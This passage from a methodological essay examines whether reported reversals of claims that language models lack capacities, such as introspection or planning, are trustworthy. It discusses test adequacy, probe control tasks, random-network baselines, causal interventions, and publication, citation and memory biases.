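Weak tests are harder to recognise, because their results look like evidence that a capacity is absent. The dispute over introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states, has produced several examples. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) found no sign of introspection in 21 open models. A model's answers to grammar questions predicted the probabilities it gave to sentences no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model.

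*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that Claude has a limited form of introspection. Lindsey added patterns for particular concepts to Claude's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey calls this ability "highly unreliable".

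A test can miss a model's ability to detect injected concepts if developers have trained the model to deny having thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma3-27B normally detected 10.8 per cent of injected concepts. When the researchers suppressed its trained tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

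The layer at which researchers alter a model's internal activity matters too. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activity for one of nine sentences in the open model OLMo 3 32B and had the model choose which one. It was right 89.6 per cent of the time when they altered the first layer, but only 37.7 per cent when they made a change of the same relative strength a few layers later, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Testing only the later layer would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

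Tests that seem to find introspection can be weak as well. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added trials in which the wording of the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Their four models often reported an injection in these trials too, so the models may notice that something is unusual without recognising that someone has altered their internal activity. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to report an internal signal correctly by relying on other signals that merely correlate with it. Either problem could lead a coder to mark a claim as overturned when it had not been properly tested.

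### What an adequate test needs

First, the test needs a known-positive check, meaning a run on a system that certainly has the capacity. If the test misses the capacity there, a negative result on another system is no evidence that the capacity is missing. In the study of planetary orbits, the comparison model was the known positive.

The test also needs a matched control, a comparison that differs from the real case only in the thing being tested. Song and colleagues used nearly identical models as controls. Any model is likely to predict itself better than it predicts a very different model, simply because it resembles itself. Without similar models for comparison, this advantage could be mistaken for self-knowledge.

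A proper test also requires enough data. Failing to find a statistically significant effect does not show that the effect is small, so researchers should calculate how large an effect would still be consistent with their data.

Finally, the researchers have to state beforehand which result would count against the claim. Otherwise, a defender can dismiss any success by saying that it did not demonstrate the capacity in question. Claims about felt experience are roughly in this position now.

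### The masked introspection study

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) comes closer to meeting these conditions than most work on the subject. It tests whether eight open-weight language models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, can report on their own computation.

Ferrara gave each model ordinary test questions, such as school arithmetic problems, and recorded a normal run. In a second run, Ferrara altered something inside the model, usually its activity at layer 16. The model then had to say whether its computation had changed and how sure it was. In some trials, it also had to say where the change was and what kind of thing had changed.

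Three controls accompanied these runs:

- In sham runs, Ferrara altered nothing but asked the same questions, so a model gained nothing by always claiming to notice a change.
- In other runs, Ferrara made a random alteration, ideally one that disturbed the model's output just as much as the targeted one. This tests whether the model is reacting only to general damage.
- An unaltered copy of the model answered from the visible text alone. If the copy could guess correctly, a correct answer from the altered model would not require any access to its internal activity.

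The main score is the chance that the model's report points more strongly to a change in an altered run than in a sham run, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. None of the eight models reliably beat guessing. Ferrara collected far more data on two of them, and over their 11,216 pairs of runs the score was 0.5007. Ferrara calculated that any advantage over guessing missed in these data would be smaller than 0.0015. One of the two models, Mistral-7B, had scored 0.527 on 74 pairs, but its score fell to 0.501 on 3,646.

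For the known-positive check, Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations, then tested it on 100 new ones and 100 sham runs. It got all 200 right, so the procedure can register success. Ferrara also trained linear probes to detect alterations from the models' internal activity. At layer 16, probe accuracy was 95.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 75 per cent for Mistral-7B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At later layers the probes made no errors on 48 new examples, so the information was still available shortly before the models answered.

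The study has a written rule for interpreting these checks. If the trained model fails, or if the probe finds no trace of the alteration at some site, a null result there is evidence only about the instrument, not about what a model can report. If both checks succeed, a null result shows a limit on what the tested model can report under the tested conditions, but it does not show that the model lacks all introspective access.

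#### Refusals and null results

A model's refusal to answer doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. When Ferrara asked three of the models which layer had changed, they said in 967 of 1,184 trials that they couldn't name one. Another 129 replies contained no usable answer, and only 88 offered a guess. Ferrara therefore treats this result as a refusal, not as evidence that the models can only guess. Ferrara also excluded a ninth model, Qwen3-14B, which gave a usable reply in only 5 of 384 trials because it used up its 128-token limit on preliminary reasoning. Ferrara attributes this to how the study asked the question, not to an inability of the model.

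Qwen2.5-7B did answer. In the eight-model comparison, whenever it gave a usable answer, it reported that nothing had changed, after both altered and sham runs, which is a null result for its yes-or-no answers. But its stated confidence averaged 0.62 after a real alteration and 0.86 after a sham, and confidence alone distinguished the two with a score of 0.647 on the same scale as before. So it would be wrong to claim that this model's self-reports contain no information about the alterations.

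#### How far the null result reaches

One weakness of the known-positive check is that training the extra model to report alterations also taught it what the question meant and how to answer. An untrained model might have the ability and still answer "no" by default, as Gemma3-27B seems to have done. Ferrara also required replies in a fixed machine-readable format, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B.

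The probes covered only two of the eight models, so claims about the other six are closer to untested than to upheld. The random alteration matched the real one in its effect on the output for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral-7B it was about 40 per cent too disruptive, and for the other six it matched the real one only in size.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which appeared the following month, shows how narrow the null result is. Zou, Sun and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, one of Ferrara's eight models, by injecting a concept at one of ten positions and asking the model to identify the position. Llama was right 44 per cent of the time on average, against 10 per cent for guessing. However, the researchers had chosen the layer, strength and concepts that worked best in earlier trials, and Llama also reported a change in more than a third of the runs where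 there was none. When the alterations were random but of the same size, accuracy was below chance, so the model may be able to report some kinds of alteration and not others.

The general claim that language models cannot introspect is disputed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they would act), while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. The much narrower claim that Qwen2.5-7B's yes-or-no answers do not reveal Ferrara's alterations has held up.

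### How to count untested claims

An overturn rate can reasonably leave out untested claims only if the tested ones are a fair sample of all claims, which is unlikely. Researchers tend to test claims that need few resources to test, that concern models whose files they have, and that they already doubt.

Ferrara's study shows on a small scale how missing cases can distort a result. In the part that covered three models, 14.4 per cent of replies were unusable after a real alteration and 11.1 per cent after a sham. The estimate of detection was slightly positive when Ferrara left these replies out, but negative when Ferrara counted them as failures to detect anything. Neither estimate was good evidence of detection.

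Counting untested claims among the ones that held would be just as misleading, because nobody has tested whether they hold. It would also favor vague claims. "No language model is conscious" would count as a success for as long as nobody could say what would refute it, and this would make claims of absence in general look more reliable.

Untested claims should therefore be counted separately, even though the overturn rate then becomes a range instead of a single figure. The list should also record why each claim is untested. Researchers could test closed models if they had better access, and could replace a weak instrument with a more sensitive one, but to test claims about felt experience they would need to agree on what would count as evidence.

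Recent claims cause a similar problem even after someone has tested them because, like the newer medical trials, they have had less time to be contradicted. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that each survivor lived at least until the study ended. The claim that Othello-GPT had no linear code for the board was refuted in less than a year, and a list compiled in the meantime would have shown it as unrefuted.

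Suppose a list contains 40 claims from 2023, of which 10 were overturned within two years, and 60 claims from 2026, of which 2 have been overturned so far. The combined rate is 12 per cent, but the two-year rate for the older claims is 25 per cent. To give each claim the same amount of time, compilers can include only claims at least two years old and calculate the share overturned within two years of publication.

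A claim's age is only a rough measure of how much it has been tested. Researchers might run a dozen good tests of a claim about a popular open model in one year, but none in five years for a claim about the internals of a closed model. Anyone compiling these claims should therefore also record how many adequate tests each one has had.

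## Does a reversal show that the original claim was wrong?

A reversal doesn't always show that the original claim was wrong. The new evidence may concern a different model or capacity from the one in the claim. It may also be mistaken, because interpretability methods sometimes produce false positives. Either error makes a correct claim look wrong and raises the overturn rate.

### Old models and new evidence

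A new model's success can't refute a claim about an old one, but people may still remember it as another time sceptics were wrong about language models.

Bowman (2022), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, gave an early account of how this confusion arises. Underclaiming means implying that the best current systems are much less capable than they are. Bowman drew a random sample of ten papers that analysed language models at NAACL 2021, a leading conference on language processing. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which Google had released in autumn 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. At another large conference later that year, the median lag was two years.

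A lag that long can matter a great deal. Winograd schemas are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to interpret a pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." On one set of these, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a model from 2020, got 96 per cent right. The two models are similar enough to work with that researchers could usually have run the same analysis on both.

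DeBERTa's 96 per cent on Winograd schemas refutes a 2021 claim that "current language models" fail at them, but not the claim that BERT does. The 2021 claim was already false when it appeared, because DeBERTa existed by then. It was too broad, though it may have been right about BERT.

Later papers can also widen a claim's scope. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting text to the passages in a reading test, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages. Yet Bowman found highly cited papers published after that which still used the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. If a coder copies the claim from one of these papers, attributes it to Jia and Liang, and marks it as overturned, the coder has recorded the reversal of a claim they never made.

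A few such errors can greatly change a rate. Suppose coders mark 12 of 40 claims as overturned, or 30 per cent. If the contrary evidence for 7 of those 12 comes only from models outside the claim's scope, the correct figure is 5 of 40, or 12.5 per cent.

### How far behind are the models that papers test?

*Frontier Lag*, the audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, is a much larger and more recent measurement of the lag. They collected 18,574 papers, nearly all from January 2022 to April 2026, that test named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number and puts GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

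The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by about 4 points a year. In 185 of 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, although most of these papers named only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Fewer than one in five of the papers available to the audit in full gave a test date, so for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. If the tests took place on the day of publication, the median gap is 14.84 points, and if they took place a year before publication, it is 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

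The audit also estimates that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" rather than the models tested, and that this is becoming more common. General conclusions drawn from old models produce spurious reversals a year or two later. But most of these papers measure how well models perform tasks, so the 52.5 per cent may not apply to claims about what networks contain.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the results would change on newer models. They note that a result from an older model is not necessarily wrong. Some failures do persist, such as the reversal curse, which reappeared in models trained years after its discovery. Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether papers with negative conclusions used older models than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference. The estimate was 0.29 points in the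 opposite direction, with a margin of error that included zero. Testing outdated models therefore seems to be common among researchers in general, not just sceptics.

A model's settings can matter as well as its age, but only about a fifth of the full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode reported whether it was on. If the same model later succeeds with a better prompt, this is fair evidence against a claim that it lacks the capacity, because the network hasn't changed. If it succeeds by writing out its steps or using a calculator, the success may come from the steps or the calculator. For example, models that easily combine two facts when they write out their steps often fail to do so when they answer directly.

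### Claims that are too broad, and refutations of claims nobody made

Authors are at fault when they test one model and draw a conclusion about all models. They can also misread a test. Bowman criticises papers that draw conclusions from adversarial test sets, which people build by searching for questions that a particular model gets wrong. As long as a model makes any mistakes, someone can assemble a test on which it scores zero. A 2020 paper used results on such a test to claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation". The low scores hardly supported this claim, because the question writers had chosen questions for their difficulty.

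Critics are at fault when they refute a stronger claim than the author made. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning. Bowman finds the argument convincing if meaning is defined as a relation between language and something outside it. But the argument has no implications for how well a model will translate or answer questions. Under this definition, a translation program that had built a rich internal model of the world from text alone would still not have learned meaning.

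A fluent translation does not refute Bender and Koller, and neither does a network that keeps track of an Othello board. Some of the confusion about their argument comes from papers that cite them. Bowman describes one that used the argument to motivate a new training technique, as though better training could fix the problem. The technique still trained the model on text alone, so it could not have answered their objection.

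Bowman presents underclaiming largely as a reaction to hype. One reader of a draft replied that ordinary academic incentives explain underclaiming better, since it is common even in fields without hype. Researchers who propose a new method benefit if existing methods look poor and the problem looks unsolved. Many also copy citations from earlier papers without checking what the cited work showed. The reader added that it would be odd to fight hype by saying that networks can't do something and then presenting a network that can. This explanation fits papers about new systems better than papers that only analyse existing ones.

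If a paper's introduction states that current networks cannot do X and the rest of the paper presents one that can, the author never meant the denial as a lasting verdict. A list full of such denials would have a high overturn rate, but that rate would be little evidence of how often claims made after a serious investigation are overturned. Coders should therefore record whether a denial is a paper's conclusion or only its motivation.

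### Can a probe find something that isn't there?

Even when the original claim and the later finding have the same scope, the later finding may be a false positive. For example, an expressive probe may have learned the structure itself rather than detected it in the network.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to give each word in a sentence one of 45 labels, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed label, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. These labels have no basis in grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

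| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one is nearly as accurate on random rules. On a second task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a large probe learned random rules slightly better than real ones (93.0 against 92.3 per cent). Its accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

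Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

Control tasks have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself for the label. This probe scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, which made it the least selective in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other evidence in the paper suggested that it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a network's representations can't contain information about random labels. If they can, a good score on the control task isn't due to the probe alone,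 and low selectivity doesn't prove that a finding is false.

Even so, the method remains in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for judging probes. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity were right at least 99.97 per cent of the time on real labels and about 50 per cent of the time on shuffled ones. Researchers also adapt the control to test for a particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help the model when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all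 50 main probes still beat the control.

### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, 1,000 tests for a nonexistent effect will produce about 50 false discoveries.

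*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tries something similar on a neural network, using a copy of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked in its internal activity for signs of whether each review was favourable. Some patterns of activity correlated with the answer, and a simple probe scored above chance.

A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still passes along some information about which words it received. A review containing "awful" will produce different activity from one containing "wonderful". The probe can learn that difference even though the network has not computed anything about the review's sentiment.

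The first remedy is to correct for the number of tests. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this for the patterns that sparse autoencoders find. It compares each pattern with an artificial copy that has the same statistical relations to the other patterns but no link of its own to the property under study. A pattern counts as a discovery if it is clearly more strongly associated with the property than its copy is. The method limits the expected share of false discoveries, so researchers can report, for example, 129 discoveries and expect no more than 10 per cent of them to be false.

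A correction of this kind would not help with the film-review probe if its score really is above chance. For such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If there are *B* random copies and the trained network beats them all, the *p*-value is

1 / (*B* + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. When the researchers applied the test to probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others became much smaller. The Othello result does well by this standard, because the probe that read the board from the trained network failed badly on an untrained one.

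Several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, and random copies do not solve this deeper problem. Networks often contain redundant pathways, each able to produce the behaviour alone. Researchers may find one, describe it as the mechanism, and miss the others. How much this matters depends on the claim. A researcher can refute "this model never represents a word before writing it" by showing that some such representation exists and has an effect, but to refute "this model does not use Newton's law", she has to rule out other formulas that would give the same predictions.

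### What an intervention assumes

A causal intervention shows more than a probe, but it can still mislead. In activation patching, researchers copy part of a network's activity from one run into another and see whether the output changes. If it does, they usually conclude that the part they copied is responsible for the behaviour. This conclusion can be wrong because, as earlier research has shown, patching sometimes opens a route that the network doesn't normally use.

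Economists call conditions like this identification assumptions, and they expect a paper that makes a causal claim to list them. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten well-known interpretability papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods. None had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have shown a core assumption to be false, though three did some partial checking.

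Eight of the ten also relied, fully or partly, on a performance score where they should have stated an assumption. For example, researchers may report that amplifying a pattern found by a sparse autoencoder changes the model's behaviour. This shows that the pattern has an effect, but not that it is one of the network's own basic units. Other researchers have found that about a third of the patterns in a larger autoencoder have no counterpart in a smaller one trained on the same data, so the choice of units seems to depend partly on the autoencoder.

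Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so their counts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. They then had two people code 30 papers, again found no dedicated section on assumptions, and counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how they settled disagreements. But those two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where nobody would expect such a section. The first audit is therefore the better evidence, though it is small. It shows only that the papers left their assumptions unstated, so the papers' findings may still be correct.

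### A part that matters may not do what it seems to do

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested a common pattern of reasoning about attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. Researchers often assign a head a job after showing three things: removing the head harms a behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring its original activity repairs the harm. Quirke added a fourth test. If the head carries an instruction such as "add", then moving its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

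One case concerned arithmetic with clock times in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing five selected heads damaged the model's answers, and restoring the leading head's activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing that head. Quirke then moved this head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which made the addition answer about 3.4 times as likely. But when the two prompts asked for the same operation in different words, the corresponding answer became about 3.8 times as likely. The head was evidently carrying general information about the prompt, not the instruction to add.

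Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found no clean transfer in any of them. Someone who stopped after the first three tests could have announced that these models contain a movable "add" instruction, and a coder might then have marked a claim of absence as overturned.

The failures also don't prove that the models contain no such instruction, as Quirke acknowledges. To test the method, Quirke inserted a pattern already known to carry a task into a prompt that left the task unclear, and the success rate rose from 27 to 80 per cent. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same pattern had no effect. In a small network trained for the purpose, the method did override an explicit instruction, but only one of three training runs gave a usable test. The method can therefore detect some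 movable instructions, but nobody knows whether it would detect the kind that these heads might carry. Quirke says that other components and models need testing before anyone generalises.

### Interventions and replication as safeguards

These results show that particular kinds of evidence are weak. The best-known reversals have stronger evidence, so the results don't justify dismissing reversals in general.

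Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain what different kinds of evidence can support, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. A probe that predicts refusals shows only that the information is readable, and an intervention that changes how often the model refuses shows only an effect under the conditions tested. Neither shows that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it works the same way on new kinds of prompt. Claims about what would have happened on a single prompt under a change that nobody made need even stronger evidence, which researchers can seldom get.

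An intervention is most convincing when it produces a specific result that rival explanations don't predict. Removing a component and seeing the model get worse is weak evidence, because almost any damage could make it worse. In an interchange intervention, researchers predict what the new output should be, then replace a component's activity with its activity on a different input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that this distinguishes between explanations better than removal does, though a high score for one explanation still doesn't exclude another. The Othello and rhyme studies both made specific predictions of this kind, about which moves would become legal and which word would end the line.

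A reversal can itself be mistaken. Suppose 20 out of 100 claims that a network lacks a capacity are false. Researchers test all 100 with a method that finds a capacity 80 per cent of the time when it is there and wrongly reports one 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. They will overturn 16 of the false claims and 8 of the true ones, so a third of the 24 reversals will be mistaken. Replication helps with errors that depend on one team's choices.

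Suppose coders accept a reversal only if a second team confirms it, and that team has the same error rates but makes its errors independently. About 13 of the 16 correct reversals would be confirmed, along with about one of the 8 mistaken ones. About 6 per cent of the accepted reversals would then be wrong, but three more false claims would remain listed as unrefuted.

A second team's replication strengthens the evidence only if its errors are independent of the first team's. If both teams use the same oversized probe on the same sentences, the second may repeat the first's mistake. A replication is stronger evidence if it uses another method or another model within the claim's scope. Several teams have followed up the Othello finding in this way, whereas the follow-ups on rhymes have given mixed results.

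### A checklist for accepting a reversal

If a supposed reversal fails a check, the original claim has not thereby passed a test. It returns to whatever status it had before, which will often be untested. Before marking a claim as overturned, a coder should confirm four things:

1. The new evidence comes from a system within the scope of the claim as its author published it. A newer model counts only if the claim covered future models, and a later author's broader paraphrase belongs in a separate entry.
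2. The capacity found is the one that the author denied. If the author defined "meaning" or "planning" in a particular way, the finding has to meet that definition.
3. There is causal evidence from an intervention with matched controls, and its result fits the capacity better than the obvious alternatives. A probe alone is enough only if the claim was that the information is absent, and then only if the probe clearly beats both random labels and an untrained network.
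4. A second team has confirmed the finding, preferably with a different method. Until then, the coder can mark the reversal as provisional and calculate the overturn rate with and without it.

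## Do publication and memory favour the reversals?

A test of a claim can affect people's impression of the record only if the researchers write up the result and get it published, other people cite or retell it, and readers remember it. Results can drop out at each stage. If tests that overturn a claim make it through these stages more often than tests that support it, the overturn rate will look higher than it is. Most measurements of these losses come from medicine and the social sciences, and very few come from machine learning.

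A preference for publishing positive results also hides evidence for claims that a network lacks a capacity, because a null result supports such a claim and a positive result overturns it. This bias works the other way in psychology, where researchers usually claim that an effect exists, so leaving null results unpublished protects false claims.

### Results that never reach a journal

The best evidence on results that are never written up is a 2014 study by Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits of social science experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) summarises the same study as finding that strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null ones to be written up, and 40 points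 more likely to be published. So researchers seem to have done much of the filtering before any editor saw the work.

Suppose something similar happens to tests of neural networks. Researchers have run good tests of 30 claims from a list of 100 claims of absence. Ten tests find the capacity and 20 don't, so a third of the tested claims were wrong. If the researchers write up all ten discoveries but only seven of the 20 null results, the other 13 claims will look untested. The overturn rate among tested claims will then appear to be 10 in 17, or 59 per cent. The overturn rate across all 100 claims will still be 10 per cent, which is a good reason to report both figures.

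A failed search for a capacity can also support a new claim that the network lacks it. If nobody writes up the search, that claim never gets onto the list, however carefully the compilers sample published papers.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens measured the combined effect of these filters in psychology. They compared standard papers with registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Of the 152 standard papers, 96 per cent reported a positive result, compared with 44 per cent of the 71 registered reports. The gap is very large, though some of it may exist because researchers choose the registered format for ideas they already doubt.

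The closest to direct evidence in machine learning is a 2024 review by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and similar problems. In 93 per cent of the articles, the authors claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79 per cent of those claims relied on comparisons with weak versions of those methods. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. Their review covers one small subfield and concerns how well methods perform, not what networks contain. Nobody knows how many interpretability researchers have looked for something, failed to find it and moved on to another project.

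### A full count of 141 hypotheses

One interpretability project did keep a record of everything it tried. In February 2026, Kendiukhov's *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* reported the results of testing 141 hypotheses about networks trained on gene activity in single cells. Most of the tests concerned a network called scGPT. At each layer, scGPT has a list of numbers for every gene, which can be treated as a point in space. Kendiukhov tested whether the arrangement of these points reflects biology, for instance whether a gene lies near the genes it regulates.

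An AI system built on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 proposed the hypotheses, wrote and ran the experiments, and used the results to decide what to try next. It did this for 52 rounds and logged the failures along with the successes. About 70 hypotheses clearly failed and about 30 were inconclusive. The remaining 40 or so gave at least a result in the predicted direction, but how many of them count as discoveries depends on the control:

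| Standard | Hypotheses that met it | Share of 141 |
|---|---|---|
| Result in the predicted direction | about 40 | 28 per cent |
| Also beat its main control | about 27 | 19 per cent |
| Also beat the strictest control | fewer than 15 | about 10 per cent |

The controls were artificial comparisons that kept some features of the data and scrambled others. To meet the strictest standard, a result had to beat the strongest control.

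If only the 40 positive results had been published, a reader would have seen 40 successes in 40 attempts and might reasonably have concluded that scGPT contains almost any biological structure one looks for. Some individual findings would also have misled the reader. For example, the points for the genes form loops, and in each of three tissue datasets they did so more than in shuffled data at 11 or all 12 of the network's layers. But when the control changed which genes were neighbours while keeping each gene's number of neighbours, none of 24 tests found more loops than expected. Without the negative results, a reader would not know that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours.

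At least 15 hypotheses produced large effects that disappeared under stricter controls. One of them improved the detection of regulating pairs of genes by 0.112, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The improvement appeared in all six test conditions but beat the controls in only one. In the strictest audit, the average signal held up in immune tissue but not in either lung dataset.

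If a sceptic had denied all 141 hypotheses in advance, the full record would contradict 28 per cent of the denials at the loosest standard and about 10 per cent at the strictest. If only the positive results had been published, every denial with a published test would appear to have been wrong.

For one project, the study measures how different the positive results look without the rest. These percentages do not estimate how often real claims are overturned. No sceptic made the 141 denials, and the AI system chose its hypotheses by building on earlier successes and dropping lines that failed early. As a result, many of the hypotheses are variations on one another. Thirty were mainly about method, and Kendiukhov's breakdown by topic leaves them out. Of the other 111, 27 (24 per cent) beat their main control. Some of the failures may also be false negatives, because the databases of known gene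 relationships are incomplete.

### Which results other researchers cite

After publication, citations determine which papers most people come across. Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific citations favor positive results*, combined 52 studies of citation habits. Articles with statistically significant results were cited 1.6 times as often as articles without them. The ratio was 2.7 when authors explicitly concluded that their hypothesis was supported. The evidence for this bias was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences, so the bias may be weaker in computer science than these averages suggest.

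Jannot, Agoritsas and colleagues examined 458 medical articles and found that those with statistically significant results had about twice as many citations as those without. When they adjusted for the prominence of the journals, the ratio fell to 1.14, which could easily be chance, so much of the citation gap may come from where the papers appear. Whatever the reason, someone compiling examples by following references will still find the positive results first.

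Papers whose claims later fail to replicate are also cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked at 80 papers from psychology, economics and the journals Nature and Science that other teams had tried to replicate. The papers that failed had about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded. The gap existed before the replications, so notoriety from failing can't have caused it. Experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand also predicted fairly well which papers would fail. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, though they say they cannot test this with their data.

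If that explanation is right, it probably also applies to claims that a network lacks a capacity. "No language model can plan" is more interesting than "this model did not plan in these 25 poems" and much easier to refute, so the most cited claims are probably unusually likely to be overturned. Ioannidis's comparison of highly cited and less cited medical claims is consistent with this, though his samples were small.

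Even a systematic search can miss negative findings. Chauhan cites a 2019 paper by Duyx and co-authors, who warn that such findings are less likely to appear in the titles, abstracts and keywords that search systems use. The survey of limitation papers searched only titles and abstracts, so it has this weakness.

### What people retell and remember

Retelling can broaden a claim. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee reported in 2025 that language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26 to 73 per cent of the summaries they wrote, depending on the model. Chauhan adds that these summaries were nearly five times more likely than human ones to broaden a claim's scope. A summary can easily turn a null result about one model with 7 billion parameters into "AI can't do this", and a newer model's success will then look like a reversal.

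Some writers are more careful. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) revisits his statement from a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, but says the statement was probably true when he made it. He also remarks that models can now count the r's in "strawberry". People joked for years about models failing at this, and now they repeat the news that models can do it.

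Memory also adds a bias. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, some people heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When asked whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names, because those names were easier to recall.

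Most people who have read about the Othello network or Claude planning its "rabbit" rhyme will remember them, but far fewer will remember that Gemma-2-2B apparently improvised its rhyme about a crunchy habit. A list written from memory, like LawrenceC's, is especially prone to this bias.

### Famous predictions about AI

The same difficulty came up in earlier research on predictions about AI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Another was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the field, which the paper found remarkably accurate for an outsider's work. The paper's general lesson was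 that experts are overconfident.

When Armstrong announced the paper on LessWrong, a reader objected that its cases could hardly have shown anything else. The reader argued that nobody would remember cautious predictions made by experts in the 1960s, because predictions become famous when experts were spectacularly wrong or an outsider turned out to be right. Someone agreed that this was a valid point but replied that polls taken at conferences also show overconfidence, and fame doesn't affect who answers a poll.

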